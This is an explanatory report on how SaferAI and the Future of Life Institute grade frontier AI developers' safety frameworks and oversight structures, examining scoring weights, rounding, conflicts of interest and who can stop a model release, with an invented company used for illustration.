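# External scorecards of frontier AI developers' governance and safety oversight

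## What the scorecards are and what they mean by independent oversight

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scorecards of these developers are published comparisons in which an outside organisation grades several companies, on stated criteria, for how they manage the risks of those systems. Some criteria are technical, such as whether a company tests its models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Others concern governance: who decides that a model is safe enough to release, and whether anyone independent can check or stop that decision.

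External scorecards exist because a company that profits from releasing a model also tests it for danger, decides how much danger to accept and sets the release date. Outsiders see mostly what the company publishes. Most public data on model safety come from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and companies may be disclosing less than they used to. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly count by university researchers of what developers make public, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers changed some indicators in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists among its limitations that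 companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard for graders to tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

### The two main scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that works on risk management, has its own researchers rate what developers commit to in their published safety policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts grades a wider body of evidence that includes news reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The Index's section on safety policies uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the panel still assigns the grades.

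SaferAI produced the first scorecard. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported its ratings of six companies on 2 October 2024, just after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" while governments did no assessments of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) followed on 11 December, with seven experts judging six companies.

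Both organisations had published new editions by 17 July 2025, and MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) covered them together. SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers, but its 2025 edition, described in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), applied 65 criteria to the safety policies alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives SaferAI's fullest account of that method and applies it to twelve companies. The Institute published a third edition of the Index in December 2025 and a fourth in July 2026, which covered nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. SaferAI also updated its ratings that month, according to the Future of Life Institute.

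### The safety framework

Much of the evidence on governance comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

A typical framework lists a few kinds of danger, often cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and sets capability levels at which each becomes serious. For each level, the company must have specific safeguards in place before it goes further. If the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to pause training or hold back the release. A good framework should also specify who makes these decisions and who checks that colleagues follow them. Stelling et al. treat this as a separate dimension, which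 they call risk governance.

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of developers promised to publish frameworks too. By the time of SaferAI's count, twelve had done so and six had not. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

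So a document that began as a voluntary statement of intent now has legal weight in two places, and its exact wording on who may decide what has become worth reading closely. (How much weight is another matter. What would count as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear, as Stelling and colleagues point out.)

### Three lines of risk management

SaferAI takes its idea of good oversight from older industries. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. Risk managers often arrange these roles using the Three Lines of Defence, a scheme that groups people by what they do with a risky decision.

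People in the first line make the decision and are responsible for its consequences. At an AI company these are the chief executive and the heads of product and research, who generally want to release the model. People in the second line advise and challenge the decision-makers but aren't responsible for the product. People in the third line are auditors who check, afterwards or at intervals, whether everyone else followed the company's rules and whether the safeguards work.

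Even an honest person is badly placed to judge a model that they spent a year building and that their career depends on. Stelling and colleagues write that structurally separating those who assess a risk from those who decide on it can help prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety.

The bodies that appear in the scorecards fit into the scheme as follows.

| Body | Place in the scheme | Job |
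|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Decides | A senior manager who answers for a particular risk |
| Management risk committee | Decides | Executives who meet regularly to take decisions on risk |
| Executive risk officer | Advises and challenges | A senior manager whose job is to oversee risk and not to ship products |
| Advisory committee | Advises and challenges | A group with risk expertise that meets regularly and makes recommendations to management |
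| Challenge function | Advises and challenges | A person or committee with the task of questioning management's risk decisions before they are final |
| Internal audit | Audits | A unit inside the company, separate from management, that checks whether risk controls exist and work |
| External audit | Audits, from outside | An outside body that makes the same check and publishes or reports its own findings |
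| Board risk committee | Above all three lines | Directors who oversee management's decisions on risk |
| Whistleblowing channel | Around all three lines | A route for staff to report breaches, with protection from retaliation |

Real companies fit the table loosely. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version that Stelling and colleagues read, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions to train or deploy models and also oversees how the company carries out the policy. The first duty is a decision-maker's and the second an adviser's, and SaferAI's researchers could not tell which role the officer was meant to have. An officer who approves a release and then examines whether it followed the rules is examining their own work. This is why, under SaferAI's criterion, a risk officer should be responsible for the risk process running properly but should not own the risk.

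A scorecard can also credit one committee in two roles. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. SaferAI credits the board as a management risk committee, which takes decisions, and gives it partial credit as a challenge function, which questions them.

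"Audit" can also mean checking whether staff followed the procedure, whether the safeguards work, or whether the company judged the risk correctly. A company may pass the first check and fail the other two. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of procedural compliance. G42 promised internal audits of compliance with its policy, which also would not show whether the policy is effective.

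A board of directors has authority over management because it can replace the chief executive. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic also has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic consults the Trust on changes to the policy and sends it reports on capabilities and safeguards.

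The whistleblowing channel is for cases where the other oversight mechanisms fail or someone gives them bad information. Who receives the reports matters as much as whether they are anonymous. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to members of the board. Otherwise, an employee with evidence against the officer would have to report it to that same person.

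### Four questions about any oversight body

None of these titles settles how independent a body is. Oversight independence means the degree to which the people who check a safety decision are free of the people and incentives behind it, and have the power to change it. Four questions bring out most of what the definition requires:

1. Does the body exist?
2. Whom does it report to?
3. Can it stop a release?
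4. Can management overrule it or remove its members?

Larkfield, an invented developer, has a safety framework that provides for a safety committee of five senior researchers. The committee meets before every major release, reads the test results and writes a recommendation to the chief executive, who appoints the members and makes the final decision.

In spring the company finishes a new model. Tests show that it gives a novice enough help with growing a dangerous pathogen that the framework requires adequate safeguards. They also show that the current safeguards block most, but not all, attempts to get this help. The committee recommends a six-week delay to repair the safeguards, but a competitor plans to launch in ten days. The chief executive reads the recommendation and releases the model on the original date. Nobody at Larkfield has broken the framework, because it lets the chief executive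 judge which safeguards are adequate.

Anyone who reads Larkfield's framework can confirm that its advisory committee exists. SaferAI gives marks for such a committee if the framework describes a specific body that has enough risk expertise, meets regularly and advises management. Larkfield's committee meets all of these criteria, but it would still meet them if the chief executive ignored its recommendations.

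The research team reports to the chief executive, whose decision it reviews. The directors learn of the disagreement only if the chief executive chooses to tell them. If the team's recommendation went to the chief executive and a board risk committee at the same time, the researchers would have no more formal power, but people able to reverse the release would know about the objection in time to act on it.

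The committee cannot stop the release. It can only recommend, and the framework has no step at which its objection holds anything up.

Management can overrule the committee and remove its members. When a chief executive overrules a written recommendation, the document remains, and an auditor, a court or a journalist may find it later. The power to remove members leaves less evidence. A researcher who expects to lose their seat after a second objection may write a milder memo the next time, and the committee will then appear to agree with the chief executive.

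OpenAI's arrangement resembles Larkfield's in that its Safety Advisory Group reviews test reports and makes recommendations, but leadership can make decisions without the group's participation. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such an advisory committee but 50% for having people who can challenge management. OpenAI differs from Larkfield in that its board can reverse those decisions. The Future of Life Institute still recommended in July 2026 that the company end leadership's ability to override the group.

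Google DeepMind is harder to classify. The second version of its framework named three councils with governance roles, but the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the framework whether a particular council still has a role. In the Institute's view, it also remains unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

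Safety committees should not necessarily all have a veto. Methods for measuring these risks are immature, a committee can be wrong, and its members lose little from a needless delay. A veto also creates a problem within the three-line scheme, because an adviser who holds one becomes a decision-maker, and somebody else must then challenge the adviser. SaferAI and the Institute therefore want slightly different things. SaferAI wants a risk officer who does not own the risk and so is separate from the decision, while the Institute wants a body with the power to halt a release.

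A company could satisfy both by giving a body above management the power to stop a release. At Larkfield, an objection from the safety committee could automatically suspend the release until a board committee ruled on it. The researchers would remain advisers, but the chief executive could no longer overrule them alone. Directors have commercial interests too, so this would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. An external auditor is more independent than any director but usually has no power over the release date.

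Published frameworks answer the four questions unevenly. A company that has set up a committee has good reason to name it, and some frameworks describe reporting lines in detail. The wording on stopping power tends to be vaguer, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most frameworks who holds the final decision or a veto. None of SaferAI's governance criteria covers who appoints or dismisses the members of an oversight body, so a company could earn full marks on all of them even if its chief executive could replace the whole safety committee after it objected.

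## How SaferAI turns a safety framework into a percentage

SaferAI's researchers grade a safety framework promise by promise, using 65 criteria in four dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it would notice reaching that limit. Risk treatment covers what it does about the danger, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total score. Risk identification has only 9 criteria and risk treatment has 21, so a single criterion in risk identification tends to count for more.

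### From a clause to a mark

Every criterion has a checklist of what the framework should contain. One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for each kind of danger. SaferAI accepts either numbers, such as deaths for biological risks or economic damage for cyberattacks, or a description of a scenario.

Meta received 75% on this criterion because its framework lists, for each kind of danger, the catastrophic outcomes the company must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI gave figures (more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but received 50% because it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase and received 10%. A framework can therefore score higher by describing outcomes for every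 danger than by giving figures for only some. Two further criteria require more exact tolerances. All twelve companies scored 0% on the stricter one, which requires a tolerance expressed as severity multiplied by probability.

Marks can take seven values:

| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the matter |
| 10% | A bare mention, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some evidence of thought, but sparse detail |
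| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The values are closer together at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing a passing mention from no mention requires more precision than distinguishing two middling provisions. Only one of the 780 marks in SaferAI's paper on the twelve companies is 100%. Anthropic earned it for specifying how often it would test its models, both by elapsed time and by growth in computing power.

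SaferAI gives higher marks for firm commitments than for optional ones. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework said that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, "will be updated" as the company learned more. The third version said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered the mark. xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, but by August it had changed this to "may notify". SaferAI reasons that a framework sets out in advance how a company will respond to a danger, so that staff and regulators can hold the company to it, which they can't do if the wording is "may consider". On some criteria, it makes an exception for companies that let outside auditors verify what they do. On others, it gives a company the better of two marks, so that thorough outside testing can make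 up for weak in-house testing.

One researcher initially scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasoning was sound and that companies were treated equally. Together they read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements, which SaferAI publishes along with quotations from the frameworks.

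Because one person marked governance and another marked the rest, comparisons between companies are more reliable than comparisons between dimensions. If the person marking governance was slightly more generous, every company's governance score would be a little high, and a check for consistency between companies wouldn't catch it.

The scale is also easy to misread as a measure of what companies do. The researchers see only what the companies have promised, and SaferAI concedes that practice may be better or worse. Yet Semafor described 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion, and SaferAI's own definitions of the higher marks use the word "implementation". beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's website as saying that it rates companies' "risk management practices".

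### How much a risk officer is worth

SaferAI chose the weights according to its own view of how much each criterion matters. A sheet from the Future of Life Institute with SaferAI's governance marks for July 2025 shows how they combine. Risk governance makes up 25% of the total, advice and challenge makes up 20% of risk governance, and the executive risk officer makes up 17% of advice and challenge:

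0.25 × 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.0085

A perfect mark for the risk officer criterion therefore adds 0.85 points out of 100 to a company's total. Anthropic's mark of 75% adds about 0.64 points. The paper on the twelve companies gives the criterion's weight as 16.7%, or one sixth, which lowers the two figures to 0.83 and 0.63. With the paper's more exact fractions, the main governance criteria can add the following amounts.

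| Criterion | Weight within its group | Weight of the group within governance | Most it can add to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 16.7% | 20% | 0.83 points |
| Advisory committee | 16.7% | 20% | 0.83 points |
| Challenge function | 16.7% | 20% | 0.83 points |
| Management risk committee | 25% | 25% | 1.56 points |
| Internal audit | 50% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| External audit | 50% | 20% | 2.5 points |
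| Board risk committee | 50% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| Oversight body outside the board | 50% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| Culture of speaking up, including whistleblowing | 33% | 10% | 0.83 points |

Having an internal auditor or a board risk committee counts three times as much as having a risk officer, mostly because audit and oversight each divide their 20% between two criteria, while advice and challenge divides the same share among six.

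"Advice and challenge", audit, and oversight together contribute at most 15 percentage points, so a company with no risk officer, auditor or board committee could in theory still score 85%. No company scores close to that, but this weighting makes the overall percentage a poor measure of oversight independence. The separate governance marks are more useful for judging it.

Some promises that matter a great deal for independence have little effect on a company's score. SaferAI asks whether a company commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression, and all twelve companies scored 0%. Making this promise in full would add less than a fifth of a point to a company's score, because the criterion is a small part of one small component of risk treatment. By contrast, covering the main risks in the research literature is worth up to 5 points.

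### The results for twelve companies

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%, and no company passed 50% in any dimension.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
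| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

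The order of the top companies depends on their governance scores. If one averages only the other three dimensions, OpenAI leads with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 falls from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's choice to make governance a quarter of the total is defensible, but a reader who cares mainly about technical safeguards would rank these companies differently.

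SaferAI uses the last row, the peer ceiling, to answer the complaint that its standards are impossible to meet. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found at any rated company on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, and even Anthropic could gain 20 points by copying others. SaferAI argues that because some company has already written each of these provisions into its framework, low scores may reflect companies' choices about what to promise more than limits on what they can promise.

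The argument is stronger for some dimensions than for others. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, and companies can copy practices that older industries have used for decades. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. SaferAI suggests that companies there may need methods that don't exist yet, such as a reliable way to show that a set of safeguards keeps risk below a stated limit.

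SaferAI also identifies a problem with the ceiling. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A company with less capable models may find it easier to make an ambitious promise because it is under less pressure to carry it out. The ceiling shows that at least one company was willing to publish each provision, which is weaker evidence than a company having followed all of them at once.

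The ceiling differs by a few points between copies of the paper. The 54% figure comes from the copy that discusses Anthropic's February 2026 policy change and includes references that SaferAI checked in March 2026. It matches that copy's tables, where the four ceilings of 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% average just under 54%.

### Why the editions do not form a series

In 2024, SaferAI graded companies out of 5, drawing on all of their public documents. Only a grade above 4 counted as strong risk management, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the 2024 ratings. In 2025, SaferAI assessed only the companies' safety frameworks and switched to percentages.

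SaferAI had three reasons for the narrower reading. First, a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. For instance, Anthropic published work in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Its framework doesn't mention the practice, so SaferAI couldn't tell whether the company still did it. Second, companies publish very different amounts, which favoured the large ones. Third, system cards, which describe individual models, vary in depth even within one company.

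These are good reasons, but the change means that scores from the two editions can't be compared directly. MLex reported that Meta had improved from 14% to 22% between them. The 14% is equivalent to 0.7 on the old five-point scale, and it was based on different evidence. Meta may well have improved, but we can't tell from those two numbers. The same caution applies to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. Both publish a good deal of safety research, which no longer counted in 2025. Campos, SaferAI's founder, gave much the same explanation for Google's low score in 2025, saying that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

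Marks have also moved since July 2025, when SaferAI was already reading only frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives SaferAI's July marks for five companies, and the later paper differs on all five:

| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% |
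| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% |

Google DeepMind and xAI published new frameworks between the two ratings, so SaferAI had new text to mark. It recorded no new framework for Meta or OpenAI, yet OpenAI's mark for explaining why it leaves out certain risks rose from 10% to 50%. Meta's fall must come from risk modelling, the step-by-step account of how a danger could lead to harm. The weights imply that its mark there dropped from about 70% in July to 41%. They imply that Anthropic's and OpenAI's marks for risk modelling fell too, which suggests that SaferAI became stricter about it for every company.

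SaferAI says it keeps its methodology fixed so that readers can compare a company's successive frameworks. It also says that whenever one company updated its framework, SaferAI reviewed the other companies' marks for consistency, which may explain some of the shifts. A changed mark therefore doesn't necessarily mean a changed framework. The totals changed less than the marks that make them up. Anthropic's total went from 35% to 34% and Meta's from 22% to 21%.

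The most common objection to ratings of this kind is that the marks depend on judgement. SaferAI accepts that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. It has several people review each mark, repeats the process until disagreements are minimal, and publishes the reasons so readers can judge for themselves. It gives no figure for how often its researchers disagreed at first. Raising the mark on the risk officer criterion from 25% to 50% adds about 0.2 points to the total. The same change on one of the most heavily weighted criteria adds 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. Differences of one or two points in the overall ranking are therefore best treated as ties.

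Another problem with Anthropic's score is that it applies to a policy the company has since replaced. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, after SaferAI had closed its assessment, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. The new version also has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, with rules for choosing the reviewers and for what they may see.

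Under SaferAI's weights, a company can withdraw one of the best-known promises in the field and barely change its overall percentage. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth up to 3.25 points, and Anthropic received half of that. If SaferAI cut that mark to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic's total would fall by about 1.6 points, to roughly the same as OpenAI's. The provisions for external review could add back at most 0.6 points on the external audit criterion.

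SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after the twelve-company paper. The 34% should not be quoted as a score for Anthropic's current policy, and a newer figure is useful only if it is accompanied by the version of the policy that SaferAI assessed.

### SaferAI's yardstick and its work for G42

SaferAI grades companies against a standard it wrote. The 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and others published in 2025. MLex reported that SaferAI scored companies against texts such as the EU's Code of Practice and the G7's Hiroshima Process, but SaferAI says only that its criteria resemble some provisions of the Code, and leaves a proper comparison to future work. A rater with a different theory of good risk management would have chosen different criteria and produced different scores.

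SaferAI also set the standard well above what companies now do, and calls it "aspirational". It argues that regulators, investors and the public may expect these frameworks to give the same assurance as risk management in other dangerous industries, and that a lower standard would hide how far companies fall short. That is a fair purpose for a rating, but it means that Anthropic's score of 34% is the share of marks its promises earned on a list that includes several things no developer has yet done. The score does not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe, or that it would fail an inspection under any existing law. Comparing the score with those of other companies and with the peer ceiling is more informative than the percentage alone.

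SaferAI has a conflict of interest over G42, because it helped write the company's framework and then scored it. G42 came third out of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses the conflict in its paper, but does not say there which of its people worked on the framework or whether they stayed out of the scoring.

Advisers who know the checklist will tend to produce a document that follows it, and that document will score well even if the marking is fair. G42's high mark may therefore reflect good advice on writing a framework as much as good risk management. The published reasons for the marks offer some protection, because anyone can compare G42's wording with that of a company that received a lower mark for a similar clause.

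The conflict has little effect on the peer ceiling. G42 alone holds the top mark on three criteria: the management risk committee, external audit, and written security requirements for each level of capability. If the next-best company's marks replaced G42's on those criteria, the ceiling would fall by about 1.5 points, to 52%.

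## How the Future of Life Institute's panel grades companies

The Future of Life Institute leaves much more to personal judgement than SaferAI does. The Institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, sort it into six domains and send it to seven outside experts, who give each company a letter grade for a whole domain. No formula converts the indicators into a grade, so the reviewers decide for themselves which evidence matters most.

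The Summer 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and three Chinese companies: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Institute chose them based on their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026 and on whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research.

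### What the reviewers receive

Most of the evidence is public: companies' policies and research papers, system cards, benchmark results, interviews with executives and press reports. The Institute also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began. Sixteen of the survey's 34 questions concern whistleblowing and six concern outside testing before release.

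The reviewers received their grading sheets on 3 June, the day of the evidence cut-off, so they judged companies on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and on the policies then in force. The sheets also summarise relevant laws in China, the European Union and three American states. Chinese developers publish few voluntary commitments, and the Institute thinks this may be partly because companies in China respond to regulations and official standards instead. Reviewers may use the legal summaries as background but don't have to grade against them.

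| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of the company's current flagship model, by its own staff and by outsiders |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework, under SaferAI's four headings |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
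| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and positions on regulation |

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the December 2025 edition. The Institute added one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use, both under Current Harms.

The Institute cannot check most of what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It also chose indicators on which outsiders can see that companies differ meaningfully. For instance, it doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. An important safeguard can therefore have no effect on a company's grade if outsiders can't observe it. The Institute concedes that its approach may undervalue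 safety culture for the same reason.

### From letters to a score

Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. Each grading sheet describes what an A, B, C, D or F looks like, so in principle every company could earn an A or every company could fail. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally whether it has four indicators or ten.

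An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. Each plus adds 0.3 and each minus subtracts 0.3. A company receives an overall grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value, so a C+ requires a score of at least 2.3.

Under this rule, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, which also appears on the Institute's scorecard. However, one sentence in the Institute's full report still gives OpenAI a C+ beside the score of 2.28.

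A fall of 0.03 is too small to tell us anything about OpenAI. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives the company a C where another expert would have given it a B. The overall score drops by:

1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.033

That is already more than the total change in the score. Between the two editions, the Institute also added two indicators and a reviewer, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford. Either addition could have changed the score by as much, even if OpenAI had done nothing differently.

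The letters also lose information within each domain. Anthropic received a C+ for Risk Assessment, a B- each for Current Harms and Safety Frameworks, a D+ for Existential Safety, a B for Governance and Accountability and a B+ for Information Sharing. Anyone who averages those grades gets:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The Institute reports 2.66 because it averages the numerical domain scores, whereas the published letters are rounded down. Averaging the letters gives a lower figure than the official one for all nine companies. The last column of the table shows the grade each company would have received if the Institute had rounded to the nearest letter value.

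| Company | Average of the six published letters | Official score | Official grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
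| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine companies would have a better grade under ordinary rounding, and only Mistral would fail. One of the Institute's headline findings, that three companies failed (one each from the United States, China and Europe), therefore depends partly on where the Institute sets its grade cut-offs. Strict cut-offs are reasonable, and many universities use them, but the numerical scores are a better guide than the letters to how far apart two companies are.

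Rounding scores to letters can even change the companies' order. Alibaba Cloud's published letters are better than Z.ai's, yet Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead because rounding lowered its scores more. An F covers every score from zero up to 0.7, so the letter can obscure large differences between scores, and several companies have three or more Fs.

### Where independent oversight appears

Governance and Accountability looks like the natural place to find out whether anyone can check a company's safety decisions. But three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of the policy the public can see, how good the policy is, and whether staff feel able to use it. The remaining indicator, Company Structure and Mandate, asks whether the company's legal form includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. (The full report's one-sentence definition of the domain doesn't help,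 as it mostly describes how openly companies share information.)

Evidence on risk officers, audits and the board's power over releases falls mainly under the Risk Governance indicator in Safety Frameworks. For example, reviewers raised the objection that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group under Safety Frameworks rather than Governance and Accountability.

The Risk Assessment domain contains the evidence on outside scrutiny of a company's tests. Its indicator on independent review measures whether a company pays or invites outside experts to verify that it carried out its dangerous-capability tests as reported, and to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. A separate indicator covers tests that outsiders run themselves before a release.

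A company can do well on outside testing, where a laboratory may examine a model for a week and find little, even if nobody independently reviews the company's own, much longer programme of tests. The Institute found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still received a C+ for Risk Assessment because reviewers could credit them for the domain's other indicators.

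The split between Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment also separates what companies have committed to from what they did for a particular model. For example, Anthropic's framework provides for external reviews of its risk reports, and the panel counted this in its favour under Safety Frameworks. But under Risk Assessment, the entry on independent review for Claude Opus 4.7 reads "Not Mentioned".

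If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, "Company Structure and Mandate" and "Risk Governance" would each make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and the two indicators on outside review and testing would make up about 2.8% each. These four indicators would total roughly 14%, while the three on whistleblowing would total 12.5%. These figures are only rough guides, since reviewers choose their own weights.

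Reviewers who agree on every indicator can still give a company different grades if they weight the indicators differently. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose chief executive overruled its safety committee, publishes an excellent whistleblowing policy that its staff trust. Two reviewers both give it 4.0 on each of the three whistleblowing indicators and 1.0 for its legal structure. A reviewer who weights the four indicators equally arrives at 3.25, a B. One who gives legal structure as much weight as the three whistleblowing indicators combined arrives at 2.5, a C+.

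The grade wouldn't show in either case that Larkfield's chief executive can ignore the safety committee, because that evidence would count under Safety Frameworks. No single grade in the Index measures oversight independence, and the Institute doesn't publish grades for individual indicators that readers could combine into their own measure. SaferAI's separate governance marks are easier to use for this purpose.

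### Who pays the outside testers

The 2026 survey has more detailed questions than earlier editions about the outside organisations that test models before release. Question 17 asks companies to name these testers, and question 18 asks about their independence, including financial ties, governance ties (such as shared directors) and material commercial dependency, meaning heavy reliance on the developer's business. The Institute could then give a company credit for using outside testers and judge their independence separately.

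OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. It listed the organisations that had no ties of each kind:

| Organisation | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| METR, which tests how far AI can work by itself | Listed | Listed | Listed |
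| Apollo Research, which tests for deception | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Irregular, which tests hacking ability | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| SecureBio, which tests biological knowledge | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, because of limited capacity and a longer project with OpenAI already under way. Only two of the other organisations that OpenAI listed as free of financial ties tested the model, and both are government bodies.

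OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It also gives them free credits to use its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive because the testers mainly spend them on the evaluations. Google DeepMind pays its testers too. It says it checks their independence beforehand and ensures that no payment depends on their conclusions.

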